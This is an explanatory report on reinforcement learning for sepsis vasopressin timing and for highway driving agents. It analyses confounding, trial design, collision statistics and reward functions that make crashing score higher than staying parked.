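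Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues, who have studied this problem in sepsis models, call it temporal misalignment. In principle, it can be avoided by building each state only from measurements taken before the decision. Longer time steps can let more of the drug's effect leak into the state, so four-hour steps are riskier than hourly ones. A reviewer can check for the problem by working out by hand, from one patient's original record, what the state should have been at the moment of a decision. Evaluating on other records won't reveal the problem if the same program prepared them.

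Equal time steps cause a related problem even when events are in the right order. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) compared ways of preparing the data in a simulated trial of diabetes treatment. Clinicians make decisions at irregular intervals, perhaps after 20 minutes in a crisis and after three hours when a patient is stable. If the training data put every decision exactly an hour apart, the agent learns the effects of doses that are reviewed after an hour. It may then choose a dose that is safe for an hour but harmful if nobody reviews it for three.

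Policies trained in this way adapted poorly to irregular schedules in the simulation. The usual retrospective evaluation could not detect the weakness, because it used data regrouped into the same regular steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* warns that a falsely favourable evaluation could lead a hospital to start a trial too soon, and recommends keeping the natural intervals. Because the simulation was of diabetes, it doesn't show how large the problem is in sepsis, though the mechanism isn't specific to diabetes.

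The OVISS result lost significance when the step doubled, which is puzzling because Sun and Tang had good results with both one-hour and two-hour steps. Kalimouttou and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not vary the time lag in their adjustment for confounding.

### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

Before there was a trial to compare it with, some readers took OVISS as evidence about vasopressin more than about the algorithm. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says OVISS shows that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier", but not that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

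There was already contrary evidence from other patient records. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes an observational study by Gretchen Sacha and colleagues that found no significant association between death and the time from shock onset to starting vasopressin, after adjusting for norepinephrine dose and lactate. Patients who were sicker when they started the drug did worse. Because this study also relied on patient records, hidden factors could also have affected its results.

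In autumn 2026, *JAMA* published a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin for septic shock. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that it improved neither mortality nor the other outcomes. The investigators work at Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026). The trial is almost certainly VASSPR, the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial, which also tests earlier vasopressin. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06217562* lists Intermountain as its sponsor and July 2026 as its completion date.

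PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a plan to include 2,050 patients at 13 US hospitals and count deaths from any cause within 28 days. Each hospital recommended adding vasopressin once the combined dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, switching between the two thresholds every month. Each hospital's starting threshold was chosen at random.

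This design addresses the hidden factors that could bias the OVISS results. A closely monitored patient is no more likely to fall ill in a low-threshold month than in a high-threshold one. Because every hospital uses both strategies, differences between hospitals also largely cancel out. The weakness is that clinicians could depart from the recommended strategy for any patient, and each departure makes the two groups' treatment more alike.

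The trial's two thresholds suit a comparison with OVISS. Clinicians in the OVISS records started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37, close to the trial's higher threshold. The learned rule started it at 0.20, and the trial's lower threshold is below that. If starting at lower doses had caused the better survival in OVISS, the trial should have had a good chance of showing some benefit.

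A trial with 2,050 patients in two equal groups has roughly a 65% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. Switching whole hospitals between groups each month probably lowers that chance somewhat, because patients treated in the same place and month tend to be similar. A trial of the planned size could therefore miss a benefit as large as the rough OVISS estimate about a third of the time. The trial's result is good evidence against a large benefit from a lower threshold, but weaker evidence against a small one.

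The trial also did not test the learned rule. A threshold depends only on the norepinephrine dose, whereas the rule uses the SOFA score, lactate, the time since the onset of shock and other measurements. A quarter of its recommended starts came at doses below 0.08, under the trial's lower threshold, and another quarter at doses above 0.45, over the higher one. The rule could in principle help by picking the right moment for each patient, even if starting everyone's treatment earlier has no effect.

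The case for the rule now depends mostly on that possibility, and the evidence for it is the same records, which lack the same information about infections and antibiotics. A benefit that disappears with two-hour steps doesn't look much like a precise individual effect. Confounding seems more likely to explain much of the association, although only a trial of the rule could establish that.

### Testing a learned rule on patients

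Murray and colleagues point out that most AI tools in critical care, including OVISS, have not been studied in practice. They compare such studies to the large final trials of a new drug. Reinforcement learning has reached patients in settings where a bad choice does less damage, such as the REINFORCE trial, which personalised messages about taking medication. An unhelpful message is easy to ignore, whereas an unnecessary vasopressor can restrict the blood supply to the fingers or the gut.

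The Bottom Line favours a trial in which a clinician checks a learned agent's decisions for danger. It also advises updating the OVISS model before the trial with newer offline learning methods, which would presumably restrict or penalise actions that clinicians rarely took. Both steps make sense, but a yes-or-no recommendation on one drug is awkward to test because clinicians are also adjusting fluids, norepinephrine and ventilation in the same hour, and starting vasopressin may change those decisions. The rule doesn't specify the dose or when to stop, so the trial's designers would have to decide both.

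Some of the tools for testing treatment rules in hospitals are under development. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a single-site pilot trial at the Cleveland Clinic, which is recruiting 300 patients. Software in the hospital's electronic record system randomly assigns patients to early vasopressin or to the usual timing. The trial mainly tests whether the software can produce two groups that actually start the drug at different norepinephrine doses. It does not use a learned rule, and 300 patients are too few to measure a realistic effect on deaths.

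Similar software could run a trial. The OVISS rule gives vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as clinicians do, so a trial against usual care would be hard to interpret. The rule might do better simply because it gives the drug more often, or do worse because unnecessary treatments outweigh its good choices. Comparing the rule with a fixed threshold low enough to treat about 87% of patients would avoid this problem. Both groups would then receive vasopressin about equally often, and a difference in deaths would show whether the rule chooses patients and timing better than the threshold.

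## Driving: rare crashes, simulators and reward design

A driving agent can crash thousands of times in a simulator without hurting anyone, so researchers can train it by trial and error in a way that no hospital could allow. But crashes on real roads are rare and the other drivers are people, so a policy that does well in a simulator may still be far more dangerous on the road than a bad human driver.

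### Lane changes as a Q-learning problem

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical highway agent, whose state consists of 29 numbers. Twenty-five of them give the position, speed and heading of the agent's own car and of four neighbours, the nearest cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the next one. The other four give the current lane, the target lane, the desired speed and whether the car is close to the line between lanes.

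Every eighth of a second, a DQN chooses to speed up, hold speed, slow down, move left or move right. A lower-level controller then works out the steering, throttle and braking. The Q-values therefore depend on how this controller performs each manoeuvre, so a designer who changes the controller has to check them again.

The basic reward at each step is the car's speed divided by the desired speed if the car keeps a safe distance from the others, and zero otherwise. For merging from a slip road, Yan and colleagues add a bonus for completing the merge and a penalty of −320 for a crash. An episode lasts at most 320 steps, so the penalty roughly equals the most the agent could earn in one episode. Designers often reward comfort too. For example, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts points for hard acceleration, fast steering and jerk, the rate at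 which acceleration changes.

With five manoeuvres, the agent can find the greedy action by comparing five numbers. Direct control of the steering wheel and pedals is much harder, because even a coarse grid of 61 steering angles and 21 pedal positions gives 1,281 combinations, and the network would need to learn a value for each. Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training a second network to output the action itself. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses a compromise called a parametrised DQN. In this kind of system, one network proposes a continuous setting, such as an acceleration, for each manoeuvre, and a Q-network scores each manoeuvre with its proposed setting.

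### Three deep Q-network studies

Yan and colleagues trained their agent for 500,000 steps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their system blocks any manoeuvre that would break a safe-distance rule. Abouelazm and colleagues also used CARLA. Their agent had to cross junctions without traffic lights, using a simulated camera and laser scanner. Their reward includes a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to others, and they compared it with rewards that lacked this penalty.

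In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a lane-changing agent for 5,000 episodes in highway-env, a simpler simulator. The agent's state includes an estimate of whether the driver behind it in the next lane will yield.

| Study | Test | Episodes with a collision | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Two-lane highway | 0% | 91.4% (plain DQN) |
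| Yan and colleagues | The same, with cars that cut in | 7.1% | 95.0% (plain DQN) |
| Wang and colleagues | Lane change | 7.52% | 16.74% (plain DQN) |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Junctions, light traffic | 19.6% | 35.5% (DQN without the risk penalty) |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Junctions, dense traffic | 38.8% | 62.7% (DQN without the risk penalty) |

The blocking rule probably explains most of the improvement on the ordinary highway. A simpler system that tried manoeuvres in order of Q-value and took the first safe one also had no collisions there. When other cars cut in, the rule helped the simpler system less, and that system collided in 62% of episodes.

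At the junctions, the risk penalty replaced some collisions with road departures. In light traffic, the agent with the penalty left the road in 7.3% of episodes, compared with 0.2% for the agent without it. The combined rate of collisions and road departures was still lower with the penalty, at 26.9% compared with 35.7%.

Comparisons with a plain DQN can also mislead when the new system receives better information. In *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025), a DQN collided in 53.3% of tests and a PPO-based system in 10.5%. But the PPO system also received images and predictions of other cars' movements. Without them, PPO collided in 50.0% of tests, nearly as often as the DQN.

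### What a few per cent would mean on a road

At a collision rate of 7.52%, a driver who changed lanes ten times a day would crash about five times a week. This rate overstates the danger of an average lane change because researchers deliberately put other cars in the way. Even if only one lane change in 50 involved such a conflict, the driver would crash about every ten weeks.

Yan and colleagues' agent collided in 13.4% of episodes in three-lane traffic with cars that cut in. An episode lasts 40 seconds and the car averaged 6.69 metres per second, so it covered about 270 metres per episode and crashed roughly once every 2 km.

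Estimates in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) imply that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States has one police-reported crash about every 2,000 km, compared with about every 75,000 km for a sober driver of the same age. Simulators count every contact, including scrapes too minor to report to the police, but that can hardly explain such a large gap between simulated and human crash rates.

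The agent's top speed on the simulated highway was also low, at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). With the study's maximum braking, a car needs 8.3 metres to stop from that speed. From 30 metres per second, an ordinary motorway speed, it needs 75 metres. The agent perceives other vehicles only up to 50 metres away, so at motorway speed it could not stop in time for a stationary car in its lane.

### Rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

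Some of these crashes come from incomplete learning, but others may be what the reward function asks for. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for telling the difference. Four of them identify faults in a reward function:

- It rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a safe shaping method.
- It gives a worse trip a higher score than a better one.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
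- It contains a loophole that an agent can learn to exploit.

The other four are warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications. At least 13 rewarded a particular way of driving. One penalised every lane change, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards adjusted them until the agent behaved acceptably. This can hide a bad reward function, because a reward that works for one algorithm after a short training run may produce different behaviour when another agent trains for longer.

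Knox and colleagues could compare two outcomes under the reward functions from nine publications: a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway. The car that crashed scored higher in seven of them. For instance, the reward in the original CARLA paper gives one point per metre and subtracts almost nothing for collision damage, so crashing after 500 metres scores 501, while staying parked scores 0.

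The remaining two reward functions passed this test, so Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher. One of the two came from a 2018 study by David Isele and colleagues, whose agent learned to cross junctions. It lost 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, earned 1 for crossing and lost 10 for a crash. An attempt ended after 20 seconds. If a crossing takes four seconds, the three outcomes score as follows:

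- crossing safely: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- staying parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

Let p be the share of safe crossings at which driving and staying parked have the same average score:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

Under this reward function, driving is the better choice even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. At the break-even crash rate of 16.5%, the car completes 0.835/0.165 = 5.06 crossings for each crash, plus half a crossing before the impact. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car drives about 0.11 km per crash. Under the more cautious of the two reward functions, the break-even distance was still only about 1 km per crash.

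These calculations ignore discounting. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the highest crash rate at which driving through the junction still scores better than waiting falls from 16.5% to about 13%, which is still far too high. A longer time limit raises this rate. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions with blocked views, so staying parked there scores −3. If crossing still took four seconds, driving would score better even if up to 35% of attempts ended in a crash.

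The crash penalty determines how rare crashes must be for driving to score better than staying parked. A sober teenager crashes once per 75,000 km, which is 3.75 million crossings at 20 metres each. Each safe crossing scores 1.8 more than staying parked, so requiring the agent to be as safe as the teenager would take a crash penalty of about 6.75 million instead of 10.

A very large collision penalty could easily teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They also propose measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected cost of deaths is about 13 cents per mile, which a designer can compare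 with the costs of fuel and time.

### Have driving rewards improved?

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers still often formulated driving rewards inadequately and had no common standard for them. It called for a framework to validate driving rewards.

Abouelazm and colleagues responded directly to Knox and colleagues' criticism. They removed the penalty for running out of time, made the crash penalty increase with speed and added a penalty for danger before any collision. But a stationary car still loses about 0.125 per step for being below the desired speed, while the penalty for a crash at very low speed is 25. Without discounting, waiting 200 steps behind an obstacle therefore brings the same total penalty as hitting it at very low speed.

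Knox and colleagues' test allows a rough comparison of later reward functions. If success earns S, a crash is penalized by C and staying parked scores zero, driving has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below S/(S + C). The table applies this formula to Abouelazm and colleagues' reward, Yan and colleagues' merging reward, and the rewards in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025).

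| Reward function | Success | Crash | Acceptable chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, merging | about +240 | about −200 | 55% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | +50 | −25 to −50 | 50% to 67% |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | +1 | −0.75 | 57% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | +25 | −15 | 63% |

The crash figure for merging includes half the reward for a successful run, which the agent collects before the impact. The other rows are approximate because they leave out the small rewards and penalties along the way. Some systems also have protections that work independently of the reward function, such as Yan and colleagues' blocking rule.

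By this measure, the later rewards improve on the seven that scored a guaranteed crash higher than staying parked, but all of them tolerate more crashes than the 2018 junction reward did. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, a car can also continue after a collision. If it hits another car once and then reaches its goal, it scores 0.25, more than it would get for staying where it was.

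*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses a larger crash penalty relative to the reward for ordinary progress. The agent earns at most 0.00025 per step for moving along the road. With a mid-range collision weight of 0.5, a crash at 10 metres per second brings a penalty of 1, equal to the maximum progress reward over 4,000 steps. But the paper draws each collision weight at random between 0 and 1, so the penalty can also be close to zero. This produces a mix of careful and reckless drivers in the simulated traffic.

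Designers also still run into both classic failures. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested two older reward designs with soft actor-critic agents. The agent penalised only for collisions learned to stay almost still. The agent whose reward was a weighted sum of terms for speed, collisions, lane position and smooth steering averaged 25 km/h and had 2.71 collisions per kilometre. The almost stationary agent had few crashes in total but an extremely high number per kilometre, because it covered so little distance. A report that gives only the total can make a useless policy look safe.

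### Drivers whose intentions the agent cannot see

Even with a perfect reward function, other drivers' behavior is uncertain. When the agent signals to change lanes, the driver behind may slow down or speed up to close the gap. If the agent's observations are the same in both cases when it chooses an action, the Q-value for changing lanes averages over the two outcomes.

Wang and colleagues estimate the probability that the other driver will yield and add it to the state. The estimate uses the two cars' relative distance, speed and acceleration, together with a measure of how much progress the other driver gives up to let the agent's car advance. They fitted the model to 36 recorded conflicts on a US highway. The other driver yielded in 16 and passed in 20, so the starting odds of yielding are 0.8 to 1.

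Suppose a driver who will yield is four times as likely to brake as one who will pass. Seeing the driver brake raises the odds of yielding to 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. The model treats its clues as independent once the intention is known. If relative speed and relative acceleration both reflect the same braking, the model may count it twice, which raises the odds to 12.8 to 1 and the probability to 93%. The agent would then pull out with too much confidence.

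The 2,196 frames also amount to fewer independent observations, because they come from only 36 conflicts and frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. Wang and colleagues used the measure of generosity both to label the drivers' intentions and to predict them, so the model's apparent accuracy may partly reflect how the labels were made.

### Traffic that reacts too well, or not at all

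Wang and colleagues trained the intention model on people but tested the agent among simulated drivers. One standard formula sets each simulated driver's acceleration from the gap and speed difference to the car ahead, and another determines when it changes lanes. These drivers brake when another car moves in front of them, so an agent can learn that cutting in works, although a distracted or angry person might not brake.

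Replaying recorded traffic causes the opposite error. The other cars repeat their recorded movements, whatever the agent does. If the agent brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it. The agent then receives a penalty for a sensible action and may learn to brake less.

Simulators can also give the agent information that no real car has. Yan and colleagues' agent gets the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles from the simulator. On a road, it would have to rely on sensor estimates that are late, noisy or missing, and so would the safe-distance rule.

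Rare events are missing from training because the agent doesn't drive far enough to be likely to meet them. Yan and colleagues' 500,000 training steps amount to about 17 hours, or 460 km at the agent's average speed in ordinary traffic. If an emergency occurs once every 75,000 km, the agent has a 0.6% chance of meeting at least one during training. Even if it does, further training can overwrite what the network learned from it.

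Researchers therefore stage dangerous events, as Yan and colleagues did by making neighbouring cars swerve into the agent's lane. The crash rate on the road also depends on how often such events happen:

crashes per km = events per km × chance of a crash in each event

If cars cut in this sharply once every 1,000 km and the agent crashes one time in ten, it will have one such crash every 10,000 km on average. This estimate depends on measuring how often cars cut in on real roads, and it leaves out any danger that nobody thought to include in the tests.

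### How many miles without a crash?

A test without any crashes can still leave a high risk. If each trial has a crash probability q, the chance of seeing no crash in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of q that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For small q it is approximately

q = 3/n

*Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) reports no collisions in 100 test episodes for three versions of multi-agent Q-learning. The true collision rate could still be up to 3% per episode. A rule-based method collided in up to 2% of episodes, but a method with a true rate of 2% has a 13% chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision. The test is therefore weak evidence that the learned policies are safer than the rule-based method. The learned policies also relied on a controller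 that kept a safe distance and a check that blocked risky lane changes.

Yan and colleagues recorded no collisions in 1,000 episodes of ordinary three-lane traffic, or about 290 km in total. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as one crash every 98 km. To show a rate below one crash every 75,000 km, they would need 225,000 km without a crash, or about 770,000 episodes.

Deaths are much rarer still. In a 2016 report for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to test driving. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their result that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence (3 divided by the death rate per mile, 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour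 would need about 12.5 years.

A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time. After a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If engineers change the software during the years of testing, the miles driven before the change are evidence only about the old version.

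Injury rates can be tested in fewer miles than death rates. RAND puts the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which a self-driving car could demonstrate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury. That would be useful evidence, but a car could cause few minor injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people.

A simulator can cover 275 million miles quickly, but the statistical bound then applies only to the simulated world. If the simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, running more miles won't show what happens when a driver fails to brake.

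### Value-based learning in vehicles on the road

At least one self-driving vehicle company, Nuro, has used learned action values to help drive real vehicles. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes its system. A model trained to imitate human drivers proposes several possible paths. One network estimates each path's future reward, and another estimates its future risk. If no path's estimated risk is below a threshold, a recovery policy takes over, an approach adapted from Recovery RL. The system uses an actor-critic method with separate policy networks, not plain Q-learning.

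Booher and colleagues trained the system in simulation. In a public simulator based on recorded traffic, it collided in 16.76% of tests, compared with 41.29% for the imitation model alone, but it left the road in 21.65% of tests, compared with 14.22%. On Nuro's own set of 30,000 difficult scenes, the imitation model is listed at exactly 100% for both collisions and getting stuck, so the company's figures are probably relative to that model. If so, the new system reduced collisions by 18% and cases of getting stuck by 45%.

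The simulated traffic did not react to the vehicle, so some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable. Booher and colleagues write that these tests gave them the confidence to run the policies on public roads, but they report no crash rate from those drives.

*CIMRL* therefore shows that the method was in use on roads by 2024. It does not show whether Nuro's vehicles still used it in 2026, or what other companies' vehicles use. Research on newer driving models has moved towards other training methods. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) describes how researchers now adapt methods used to train language models, such as PPO and GRPO, which adjust the policy directly. But research papers don't reliably show what software a company installs in its vehicles.

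These papers do not establish what part, if any, value-based learning plays in the vehicles on the road in 2026. A fleet's crash record would not show this either, because it reflects the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps, hand-written rules and any remote human help. Before crediting or blaming Q-learning, an investigator would need to know which component chooses the vehicle's path, how the company trained it and how often another component overrides it.
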